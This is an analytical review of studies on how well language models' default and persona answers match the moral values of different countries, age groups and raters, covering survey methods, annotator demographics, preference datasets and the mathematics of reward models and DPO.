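A model's answers can differ between languages in ways that don't resemble the differences between countries. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) examined this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers used 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, each asking how justifiable something is on a scale from 1 to 10. The model answered them ten times in each language used in the surveys. For countries with several languages, the researchers weighted the answers by the share of questionnaires completed in each.

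They then calculated the moral distance between every two countries, once from people's answers and once from the model's:

distance = √(average of the squared differences over the questions).

If two countries' answers differ by 4 points on half the questions and agree on the rest, the distance between the countries is √8, or about 2.8. If the model's answers in their two languages differ by only 1 point on the same half, the distance between those answers is about 0.7.

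The model's answers varied between languages, but the variation did not follow language families. The answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and western European countries. In the model's version of the map, distances between WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and other countries tended to shrink, while distances within each group mostly stayed the same or grew slightly. The pattern differed by subject.

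| Subject | Model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Tax cheating, bribery, fare dodging, false benefit claims | Stricter almost everywhere, with little variation between countries |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries |
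| Political violence | More accepting, and more varied between countries |

Most of the shrinking came from the second row. Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about its direction. They write that the model is stricter on these subjects than people outside WEIRD countries, but also that its answers cluster with those of WEIRD countries, which are more accepting. The second statement fits their overall argument better. The last row contains a single question, and they suggest the variation arises because the model interprets "political violence" differently across languages.

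Part of the convergence follows from the method. About 86 per cent of the Kenyan questionnaires were in English, so Kenya's model score is mostly the English answer that also represents Australia. Seven Arab countries, from Morocco to Iraq, share one set of Arabic answers, which hides any differences between them. This overlap is an artefact if the aim is to find out what the model has learned about Kenya. But a Kenyan who writes in English and doesn't mention Kenya would also get the same answer as an Australian, because nothing in the prompt indicates the country.

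The same model, GPT-4o-mini, does better when the prompt names the country. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) asked models how people in a named country regard things like divorce or drinking. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated at 0.47 with World Values Survey answers and at 0.68 with a 2013 Pew survey. The model may therefore contain more information about national differences than its answers show when language is the only clue to the country. But the correlations pool all countries and topics. Because people nearly everywhere condemn bribery more than divorce, a model could achieve much of its correlation by giving each topic the same rating in every country.

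### What "non-Western" leaves out

In the European results, the match with models' answers declines from Sweden down to Bulgaria, and Durmus and colleagues found some South American countries among the better matches. Reports that models neglect "non-Western values" make this variation sound like a simple divide between Western and other countries. Non-Western countries also have little in common as a group. On religion, for example, Japan is more like Sweden than like Nigeria.

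The evidence is also thin where the claim matters most. Vicario and colleagues list the countries covered by the latest World Values Survey wave and its European counterpart. The list includes most of Europe, much of Latin America and a good part of East and South-East Asia, but only four of the roughly fifty countries of sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe). It omits Saudi Arabia and the smaller Gulf states. A world map of alignment scores therefore can't show how well models fit the missing countries, and an average over "the non-Western countries" includes only those with data. Wightman and colleagues recommend regional surveys such as the Afrobarometer and the Latinobarómetro to fill some of the gaps.

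Coverage can be narrow even for countries on the list. Hindi is the only survey language listed for India and Urdu the only one for Pakistan, although most people in both countries grew up speaking another language. Comparing a model's answers in Hindi with "India" therefore leaves Tamil and Bengali speakers out of the model's answers, and possibly out of the survey data too. Nigeria's questionnaires were in English, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. Averaging the responses gives a single Nigerian position, though the mostly Muslim Hausa speakers of the north may disagree with the mostly Christian Igbo speakers of the south-east on many of the moral questions.

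Survey researchers have long disagreed about how much such differences matter. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites a 2011 study by Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units, with stronger effects than demographic groups or shared religions. Both can be right, since countries' average values may differ a little while people within each country differ widely.

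The alignment scores can't settle this dispute, because they measure how far a person is from a model but not in which direction. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 get the same score, even though their answers are opposite. Two countries with equal scores may therefore have opposite values.

A claim about education, income and religion would be easier to test than one about the West. In the European data, statistical models that let the effects of social characteristics vary by country predicted scores only slightly better than those that did not, so the advantage of educated and well-off people seems to be similar across Europe. It is unknown whether this pattern extends beyond Europe. If it does, a language model's default answers may suit a secular graduate in Lagos better than a devout factory worker in Sofia.

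## Are younger people under-represented?

The evidence on age is more contradictory than that on education or income. In their audit, Liu and colleagues report that both Chinese and Western models under-represent people under 29. Other studies have found that models fit older people better, that they fit younger people better, or that this varies by model.

### Where the audit's finding comes from

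The audit repeats a result from *Towards realistic evaluation of cultural value alignment in large language models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. That paper introduced the Diversity-Enhanced Framework because a model told to act as an American or Chinese citizen tends to give the same answer every time. The framework runs each survey 20 times and randomly varies where the imagined citizen lives, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and how many of its earlier answers the model has access to. The researchers gave eleven models 613 questions from American surveys and 540 from Chinese ones.

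Each run is supposed to stand for a different participant, but the prompt never mentions age, and the imagined citizens hardly differ as people. On the researchers' measure of variety, the full framework scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent without the random places and 3.3 per cent without the changes in memory. Most of the variety therefore depends on which earlier answers the model is shown, and very little on who the imagined citizen is.

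The researchers inferred an age profile afterwards by recording the sex and age group (up to 29, 30 to 49, or over 50) of the people who had given the model's preferred answer to each question. A profile counted as "matching" if the model had picked the most popular answer and as "mismatched" if it had not. People aged 30 to 49 dominated both kinds of profile, and people under 29 were scarce.

Group size alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a survey has 200 respondents under 30, 400 aged 30 to 49 and 400 who are older, and that 30 per cent of each group give the same answer as the model. The model fits every age group equally well, but only 60 of the 300 people who agree with it, or 20 per cent, are under 30. The description of the method mentions no correction for group size, and it doesn't make clear whether the profiles count people or groups. Until someone repeats the analysis with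 a correction, the result is weak evidence that models under-represent younger people.

An even age profile isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a model that answers almost at random will agree with all ages about equally. Llama-3-8B, the only base model in the study, showed less age bias than the others but also fit people's answers worst. The audit attributes the under-representation of young people to how developers in both countries collect data, but neither paper examined the ages of the people who wrote the training text.

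The audit's claim that Mistral models fit both countries better than Llama 3 models also comes from the framework paper. That paper's score is a variant of the KL divergence, averaged over nine value dimensions and both countries, so a lower score means a better fit.

| Model | Family | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin-2.9.1-Llama-3-8B | Llama 3 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral | 0.81 |
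| Dolphin-2.2.1-Mistral-7B | Mistral | 0.97 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Mistral | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-Chinese-8B | Llama 3 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama 3 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3-8B (base model) | Llama 3 | 1.76 |

The Mistral models average 0.92 and the Llama 3 models 1.25, but the best single model belongs to the Llama family. Much of the gap comes from the base model, without which the Llama average falls to 1.08. Liu and colleagues print the formula for a t-test, so the audit's mention of a Wilcoxon test is a mistake. The test gives *p*-values of 0.004 for the United States and 0.008 for China, but these overstate the evidence. The degrees of freedom imply 27 scores per family, which fits three models with nine dimensions each, although the paper lists four Llama 3 models. One model's nine scores are not independent, and three models are too few to characterise a family. Nine of the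 eleven models also have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and all date from 2024 or earlier.

### When the model plays a person of a given age

A more direct test is to tell the model how old the respondent is. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) did this using 303 World Values Survey participants from Egypt and 303 from the United States, matched on age, sex, social class, education and marital status. Four models, including GPT-3.5 and the Arabic-oriented AceGPT, answered 30 questions as each person, in English and in Arabic. The researchers compared each answer with the person's own, giving partial credit for near misses on ordered scales.

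On average, the models scored 59 per cent for the Americans and 47 per cent for the Egyptians. They also scored higher for people of higher class and education, and for older people than for younger ones. The age result is an average over both countries, both languages and all four models, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds in each country.

Higher scores for older people could also mean that older people agree with one another more. Suppose 70 per cent of older people with the same background choose their group's most common answer, but only 40 per cent of younger people do. A model that gives one answer per background can be right at most 70 per cent of the time for older people and 40 per cent for younger people, however well it represents both groups. A fair comparison would divide each group's score by the highest score possible for that group.

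The choice of questions may also have mattered. AlKhamissi and colleagues dropped an item whenever the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, because those items can't show whether a model distinguishes the two countries. If young people in the two countries agree more often than older people do, this rule removes more of the young people's items, perhaps including the easiest ones.

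Part of the problem is how the prompt asks the model to imitate a person. The researchers also told GPT-3.5 to reason like an anthropologist about the person's background before answering. Its score for Egypt rose from 48 to 51 per cent, and the match became more even across social classes and levels of education. They don't report whether the same was true across ages.

### When the model speaks for nobody in particular

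Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Generation Gap*, a University of Michigan study. (This lead author is a different Liu from the audit's.) They gave six models questions from the World Values Survey without naming an age or a country, and averaged the answers over eight wordings. They then compared these default answers with those of six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over, in each of 62 countries.

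For each of the survey's 13 categories, such as religion or security, they reduced every group's answers to three numbers and calculated the model's distance from each group. They then ranked a country's six age groups from closest (1) to furthest (6) and fitted a straight line through the ranks. A slope of +1 means each older group is further from the model than the one before it, and a slope of −1 means the reverse. The models were closer to the young in most categories in the United States and China, with exceptions such as happiness and well-being, but the pattern was less clear in Ethiopia and Nigeria.

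Ranks don't show how large the differences are. Six groups at distances of 2.00, 2.01 and so on up to 2.05 give a slope of +1, and so do six groups at distances of 1 to 6. A steep slope therefore doesn't mean older users would notice much difference.

A model whose answers are closest to those of young people may still represent them poorly. The researchers found that a model's answer can be far from those of every age group, and they suspect that preference training pushes models towards extreme positions such as firm atheism. If each generation in a country is less religious than the last, a model that is less religious than all of them will be closest to the youngest, however much it differs from them.

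The same study tried persona prompting with ChatGPT. Stating an American's age range brought no improvement in 8 of the 13 categories, but it did help on some questions. For example, it made the model report more frequent use of radio news for older people. *The Generation Gap* warns against applying such averages to individuals, because many older Americans get information from social media. A model that assumes every 70-year-old relies on the radio may treat some of them worse, even if it matches the average better.

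### Newer models differ from one another

The models in these three studies are all out of date. The 2026 European study, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested much newer models, again using their default answers. On average, those answers matched the youngest and oldest generations worst and those in between better, which seems to support both complaints.

The average is misleading, however, because the ten model set-ups had different age patterns. Suppose that half of them match all age groups equally well except the youngest, who score 0.02 lower, and that in the other half only the oldest score 0.02 lower. The average would then be 0.01 lower for both the youngest and the oldest, although no single model has that pattern. Wightman and colleagues conclude that how well a model matches young or old people depends mainly on which model they use. For education and income, by contrast,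 the direction of the differences was largely the same across models.

### Why the findings can all be true

The studies ask different things of the models, and they use different countries and generations of models.

| Study | Role given to the model | Countries | Models | Best-matched ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Diversity-Enhanced Framework) | Citizen of a named country and place | United States, China | 2024 or earlier | 30 to 49 |
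| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Person of a stated age, sex, class and education | United States, Egypt | 2023 or earlier | Older |
| *The Generation Gap* | None | 62 countries, clearest in the United States and China | 2023 or earlier | Younger |
| *People Are Not Just Their Countries* | None | 29 European countries and Israel | Mostly 2025 and 2026 | Varies by model |

Whether the model is answering by default or imitating a group probably matters most. A model's default answer can be closest to young people's answers even though it imitates them least accurately. In an invented example, people rate the importance of religion from 1 to 10, and the model's default answer is 3.

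| Age group | People's average | Distance from the default answer | Model's answer when playing this group | Distance from the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle-aged | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Old | 7 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

This model's default answers lean towards the views of younger people, but when it answers as a persona, it represents younger people least accurately because it exaggerates, portraying them as not religious at all. Researchers who study default answers and those who study personas will therefore reach different conclusions about whether the model under-represents younger people, and both will be right.

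A 20-year-old who asks this model for advice without giving an age gets an answer fairly close to the views of other young people. If an app passes the user's age to the model, the same person may get a caricature of those views. A company that uses the model to simulate a youth survey would get the caricature every time.

The two studies also divide ages differently. A 27-year-old is in the youngest group in the framework paper but the second youngest in *The Generation Gap*. If a model fits people in their late twenties much better than it fits students, the two studies will describe its fit with "the young" differently.

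The data are also several years old. One of the Chinese surveys in the framework paper dates from 2018, so respondents who were 29 at the time are now about 37. People who were 18 when the World Values Survey's seventh wave ended are now about 22. A model that matches the youngest group in that survey may therefore reflect the views of a generation that is no longer the youngest, rather than the views people tend to hold at 20. Distinguishing the two requires at least two survey waves. A model that matches people in their twenties in every wave fits an age group, while one whose best match gets older with each wave fits a generation.

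### Age and region together

Most of the world's young people live outside the West, so results from the United States or Europe are weak evidence about young people in general. Comparing age groups only within countries can also give a wrong impression of the world as a whole.

Suppose a model answers a question with 3, and the world has two countries of 40 people each. In country A, the 10 young people answer 4 and the 30 older people answer 5. In country B, the 30 young people answer 8 and the 10 older people answer 8.5. The model's answer is closer to the young in both countries. But its average distance from young people worldwide is (10 × 1 + 30 × 5) / 40 = 4, while its average distance from older people is (30 × 2 + 10 × 5.5) / 40, or about 2.9. The model is further from the young overall because most of them live in country B, where both age groups' answers are further from the model's.

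Whether this happens in practice depends on how much larger the differences between countries are than the differences between generations. In *The Generation Gap*, the models' lean towards the young was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria than in the United States and China. But because the ranking is separate for each country, it can't show how far young Nigerians are from the models compared with older Americans. Averaging individuals' actual distances from the models, with each country weighted by its population, would answer the question directly.

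The audit gives younger groups and non-Western values as two examples of under-representation. Such an average would also show how much the two overlap. If a model reflects the values of a 19-year-old in Kano poorly, training it on more text by American teenagers is unlikely to help much.

### People under 18

Surveys of adults don't measure children's values. The American surveys behind the framework sample adults, and the youngest group in *The Generation Gap* starts at 18. The European Social Survey includes people from the age of 15, but *People Are Not Just Their Countries* reports results by generation, so 15- to 17-year-olds are counted within a larger group. Even a perfect score in any of these studies would not show how a model's answers compare with the values of a 13-year-old.

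Researchers could extend the surveys to children, but many of the questions would not work. A child may have no settled view on euthanasia or the European Parliament, yet have strong views about whether to tell a teacher that a friend cheated. A useful test would be to ask children of several ages in several countries about such situations, then compare their judgements with a model's answers. Researchers would also have to establish that children of different ages understand the situations in the same way, which is again the problem of measurement invariance.

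It is less clear that a model should match children's values than adults'. A close match with adults is at least a rough sign that a model gives their views due weight, but parents and schools also have a claim to shape a 12-year-old's views, and they may disagree with the child and with one another. One could reasonably want a model to understand a child's view of loyalty to friends without endorsing it when the friend is in danger. A survey score can't separate understanding from endorsement, so it is even less adequate for children than for adults.

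Models' influence on young people may be the more pressing issue. Lyu and colleagues found that discussing dilemmas with a model, for a few exchanges each, shifted people's moral inclinations for at least two weeks. The effect could be larger for teenagers if their views are less settled, but testing this would require an experiment with them.

### How far the claim stands

The audit's claim that models systematically under-represent people under 29 is too broad. Its evidence may partly reflect the size of the age groups, and in both countries it covers, the default answers of other models from the same period were closer to those of younger people. AlKhamissi and colleagues better support a narrower claim, that some older models were less accurate at imitating younger people than older people, though this may be partly because younger people disagree more with each other.

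The European results suggest that current models do not share an industry-wide age bias. A developer who wants to know whether a product neglects young people has to test that product with and without a stated age, in the countries where its young users live.

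## At which stage of building a model are groups left out?

In their audit, Liu and colleagues attribute the under-representation of young people to data collection, but developers collect different data at each stage: web text for pre-training, sample answers for instruction tuning, and people's choices between answers for preference training. They also write rules for the people who write and compare those answers. A group can be present at one stage and missing at the next, so recruiting more young annotators, for example, only helps if young people's views are lost during annotation.

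### Web text

Most pre-training text comes from the web. Its writers never agreed to take part, and people who post a lot contribute more of it than people who mostly talk or write private messages. Outsiders can rarely measure how much of the text comes from each region or age group. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied nine models: the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, four chat models built on them, and three versions in between. Neither base model's developer has released the training text, but the researchers could compare how the models behaved before and after post-training.

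Before post-training, the models treated the groups in the study almost equally. In one test, a model read the transcript of a guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to name the secret word. Accuracy differed by about one percentage point between the dialects. In another test, the models' answers to international survey questions were slightly closer to Nigerians' answers than to Americans'.

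This doesn't show that the web text is balanced. The base models found the secret word only 5 to 8 per cent of the time, so any gap could only be small. On the survey questions, a base model that spreads its probability over all the options will look fairly close to any divided population, just as random answers scored 0.98 in the earlier example.

Web text can also bias a model in ways that later training doesn't remove. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 Reddit questions about which country is best or worst at something, such as which has the best flag, and had each model rank 181 countries as possible answers. Models built on the same base ranked the countries similarly, whatever their post-training. The reward model used to train one of them, Starling, also clearly favoured some countries, and its ranking of 21 countries correlated at 0.93 with how favourably Americans viewed them in a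 2017 Gallup poll. But the Starling chat model did not learn these preferences, presumably because such questions were rare in its training.

### Sample answers

The gaps between groups opened during post-training, and those between dialects opened mostly during instruction tuning. One instruction-tuned version of Mistral improved at the guessing game by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. The largest gap between dialects in the study grew to 17.1 points.

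The models' opinions shifted too. Ryan and colleagues used 1 − JSD to measure how much closer a model's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in other countries. The table gives this difference in percentage points for Llama 2, and a positive number means the model's answers were closer to Americans'.

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
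| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models showed similar trends, but the differences from Germany and Australia hardly changed. The shifts are small, and for Llama 2 they combine the effects of instruction tuning and preference training, because Meta did not release a version with only instruction tuning.

A model can become more useful in a language while its opinions move away from those of the language's speakers. The sample answers used to train a model called Tülu 2 were meant to be in English, but 13.1 per cent were in other languages. After training on them, the model did better on a reading test in all nine languages tested. On a second test, which asked models to find answers in a passage, it got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 of the roughly 1.3 million examples. The amount of text in a language therefore seems to matter for skill, but Tülu 2's opinions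 still shifted towards American ones, as the other models' did.

Bhatia and colleagues followed the process more closely by saving copies of four small base models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, at many points as they trained them. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

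Instruction tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the sample answers. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, the neutral share stayed almost the same, but support rose by 15 points. Each shift matched the training data, as 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

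Neither set was designed to teach values. A language model wrote the sample answers in both, so the new model learned to answer like an older one, and no group of people had a say in the positions it learned. This evidence comes from small open models, and large developers may write more of their sample answers by hand. Bhatia and colleagues show when a model takes up a position, but they did not compare the results with any population's views, so their work does not show whose position it is.

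### The people who compare answers

People most obviously influence a model during preference training, and some developers have reported who these people were. The best-known case is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and 19 of them answered a survey about themselves. Of these respondents, about three-quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 44 per cent and Americans 17 per cent. Nearly nine in ten respondents had a university degree. An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had surveyed 21 annotators, who were more often white and American.

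*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compared its participants with those of such early studies, including two by Anthropic, led by Bai and Ganguli, and one by DeepMind, led by Glaese.

| Study | People who gave their details | Aged 18–24 | Under 35 | Where they were from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai | 28 | 7% | 46% | United States |
| Ganguli | 115 | 0% | 25% | United States |
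| Glaese | 533 | 11% | 48% | United Kingdom |
| InstructGPT | 19 | 26% | 74% | 44% Philippines or Bangladesh, 17% United States |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 20% | 50% | 26% United States, 23% United Kingdom |

These figures are old, and Ryan and colleagues note that most human-written preference datasets since InstructGPT lack such figures. It is therefore unclear who rates answers for today's commercial models. Sometimes another model does the rating instead of people. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for three of the four chat models in their study, and only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences.

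Among the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, most were young and most came from outside the West. This is evidence against the idea that models neglect these groups because they don't do the rating. But OpenAI did not ask the contractors for their personal values. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The paper says the model was aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'.

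Suppose a 24-year-old in Dhaka is comparing two replies to someone who wants to move out of their parents' home before marrying. She may think the person owes it to their parents to stay. Her instructions are to judge which reply is more helpful, truthful and harmless, and in borderline cases to consider which she would rather get from a customer assistant. If one reply is clearer, she picks that one, and so would an American who thinks the person should leave. Her choice shows how well she applied the guidelines, but the data doesn't include her view of family duty.

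The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT had few chances to express their values. Only 1.1 per cent of the prompts used to train its reward model asked for a moral judgement, and 7.7 per cent asked for an opinion. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who for much of the project joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but usually only one of them judged each comparison, so we can't tell from the data whether a disagreement was a mistake or a difference in values.

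### Asking people what they actually prefer

PRISM gave its raters no guidelines on what a good reply was. Late in 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 of them then talked to a selection of 21 language models. PRISM asked each of them to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. They rated the replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

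The choice of raters affects which groups a model serves well. Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation in which a small group picks the model it likes best and everyone else has to use it. When 100 randomly drawn white Americans chose, the average rating across the American sample tended to be higher than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-white participants were worse off. The most popular model was people's first choice only 45 per cent of the time, even though they chose among at most four.

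PRISM represents different ages well, with a fifth of participants aged 18 to 24 and 7 per cent aged 65 or over. Its geographic coverage is much weaker than "75 countries" suggests. Participants had to be fluent in English and find the study on a crowdwork website. Forty-two per cent were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 23 countries were each the birthplace of only one participant. Of the 118 people born in Africa, 91 were South African, and 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East were Israeli. Thirty-one participants were Muslim and five were Hindu. Nobody in the published table lived in China, India, Nigeria or Brazil. Kirk and colleagues report that a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among Africans than overall, but they also found that samples of about 100 people give noisy rankings, so the result is weak evidence about Africa.

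### When the choices are all alike

Raters can only choose among the replies they see, and those usually come from one model or several similar ones. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, one rater may want a reply that draws on faith and another a secular reply about healing over time. If all the replies they see are secular, both raters have to pick a secular one, so they will appear to agree in the data.

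In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. For each request, they prepared a reply from each end of an axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map and a balanced reply. The survey company YouGov showed 20 of the requests to each of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences centred on the balanced replies but varied widely in every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all of their replies were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41 per cent of people had preferences at or above the lowest model scores on the two axes.

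The spread among people is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each person's score on an axis rests on perhaps seven choices. Even if people had the same values and picked at random among the three replies, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. But chance can't explain why the models stay in one corner of the map.

The similarity of the models' replies limits which preferences raters can express. When four replies were drawn in the usual way from one model, only 15 per cent of sets included a traditional reply, and 30 per cent included one that favoured survival values. A rater who prefers traditional replies therefore has none to choose in 85 per cent of comparisons. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably help, because it makes the wording more varied but not the values.

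The remedy is to tell the model to write all four replies at once and make them represent diverse values. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction contained nothing about religion or tradition, but the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30 to 53 per cent. The models could evidently write such replies but rarely did so by default.

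They then tested whether a model can learn a value from these comparisons. They took PRISM's prompts, had GPT-4o always choose the reply closest to a given value, and trained Llama models on the choices. With ordinary candidate replies, the trained models beat the original ones on that value only about as often as chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With varied candidates, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also judged these results. It rates much more consistently than a person, so the gain may be smaller with human raters.

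The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, against about 1 per cent in PRISM. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree. Raters also explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons. The dataset is a large improvement for Hindi or Portuguese speakers, but not for anyone in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

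### How much the comparisons change a model

If the candidate answers hardly differ in values, preference training should do little to a model's values, and Bhatia and colleagues report this result. They continued training their models on two widely used preference datasets, using PPO, which relies on a reward model, and DPO and SimPO, which learn from the comparisons directly. They found few differences in values between the preferred and rejected answers, which varied mostly in length, tone and style. They conclude that preference training rarely changes the values that instruction tuning has set.

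"Rarely" is too strong for some of their own figures. On climate change, PPO raised support by 20 percentage points, SimPO by 27 and DPO by only 1. The first two increases are larger than the 15-point rise in support for immigration that Alpaca had produced. Preference training on ordinary data can evidently change a model's stance on some topics, and the size of the change depends on the method.

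To test what happens when the answers do differ in values, the researchers had a model write one supportive and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. Rewarding the supportive replies raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO, but not at all with PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. When they rewarded the opposing replies instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. A position learned in instruction tuning can therefore limit later attempts to change it. If the sample answers left out a group, including its members at the rating stage may be too late unless the compared replies differ clearly in values and the training method lets the model respond to that difference.

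### Written rules

Developers' rules influence both the sample answers and the ratings. Some companies now publish their rules, including Anthropic in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec, and each of these two companies decides on the final text. When a model compares the answers according to such principles, the people who write the principles have more influence than any annotator.

The instructions for evaluating InstructGPT included a warning not to assume that "football" meant the American game or that "the president" meant the American president. This helps a model understand users outside the United States. But the instructions didn't cover whose view should prevail when users in different countries disagree about what counts as harm.

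Asking the public for rules, as Anthropic did in a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, may not reveal such differences either. PRISM's participants each wrote instructions for an ideal model, and the common themes were factual accuracy, professionalism, a human manner and avoiding harm. On average, they rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and fluency at 86 to 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. They rated the importance of a model sharing their values at 54 on average, with wide disagreement. Keeping only the rules most people support will therefore tend to produce an accurate, polite model and leave out the rules on which groups differ. To judge whether public input changed anything, one would need to see the rules before and after, along with the proposals the company rejected.

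### What the tests can detect

Tests can miss a model's omissions because the tests have omissions of their own. Ryan and colleagues took their survey questions from the 2,556 that Durmus and colleagues had used, but only 245 of those had answers from all seven countries in the comparison. A comparison of this kind has to discard any question that pollsters asked only in Jordan or Nigeria, including questions about disputes that matter mainly there.

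Several newer tests also rely on PRISM's participants. Bhatia and colleagues drew their 550 questions from its prompts, and Zhang and colleagues used the prompts in their training experiments. Liang and colleagues built DiverValue-Bench from PRISM's user profiles, with GPT-4o writing the questions. PRISM's table of birthplaces lists only one person each from Brazil, Honduras and Kenya, which confirms the suspicion about DiverValue-Bench's lowest scores.

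Who takes part also affects which topics are chosen. PRISM's American participants asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region, and abortion is one of the 11 topics on which Bhatia and colleagues tracked their models. A subject that mainly divides people in Pakistan was much less likely to become a topic, because only three participants were born there and none still lived there.

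## Why does preference training hide the values it teaches?

Preference training combines raters' choices into a single score for each answer, and very different sets of opinions can produce the same score. A developer would therefore struggle to say which values a model had learned from its raters, even with raters from every country and full records about them.

### Two populations, one score

Most reward models use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that a rater's chance of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

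P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

This is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until these chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. For a single pair of answers, we can turn the formula around and calculate the result directly:

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)).

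In the earlier example, a person wants to leave their parents' home before marrying. Answer 1 encourages them to go, and answer 2 advises them to stay. Seventy per cent of raters choose answer 1 nine times in ten, and the other 30 per cent choose it one time in ten. In the pooled data, answer 1 wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of the time. The reward difference is ln(0.66/0.34), which also happens to be about 0.66.

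In a population without camps, where everyone leans slightly towards answer 1 and chooses it 66 per cent of the time, the reward difference is again 0.66. Training the reward model separately on each camp in the earlier population would have given differences of +2.2 and −2.2. The pooled score doesn't contain these separate values, so better tools for inspecting it can't recover them. The audit's complaint that alignment methods are hard to interpret is therefore justified here.

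If each rater judges only one pair, even the raw data aren't enough to tell the two populations apart. Two similar comparisons per rater would be enough, because people in the divided population would make the same choice twice 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 55 per cent in the uniform one (0.66² + 0.34²). But a standard reward model doesn't receive the rater's identity, so it would still produce one score for everyone.

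### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The developer next trains the language model to give answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. If the training works perfectly, the result is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(*r*/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". (Some papers write β for the inverse of this number.) Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either answer. With β = 1, the trained model gives answer 1 in 66 per cent of cases, which matches the raters' split. With β = 0.5 it does so in 79 per cent of cases, and with β = 0.1 in about 99.9 per cent. The 30 per cent of raters who nearly always chose answer 2 would then almost never see it.

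This may be one reason a model in the early American comparison almost always expressed approval of President Biden. The trained model's answers still depend on the original model's. If the original model gave answer 1 only once in a thousand, the trained model would give it about 43 per cent of the time even with β = 0.1. Real training also rarely reaches the ideal result, so the formula shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

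Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

*r* = β × ln(new probability / original probability) + a constant.

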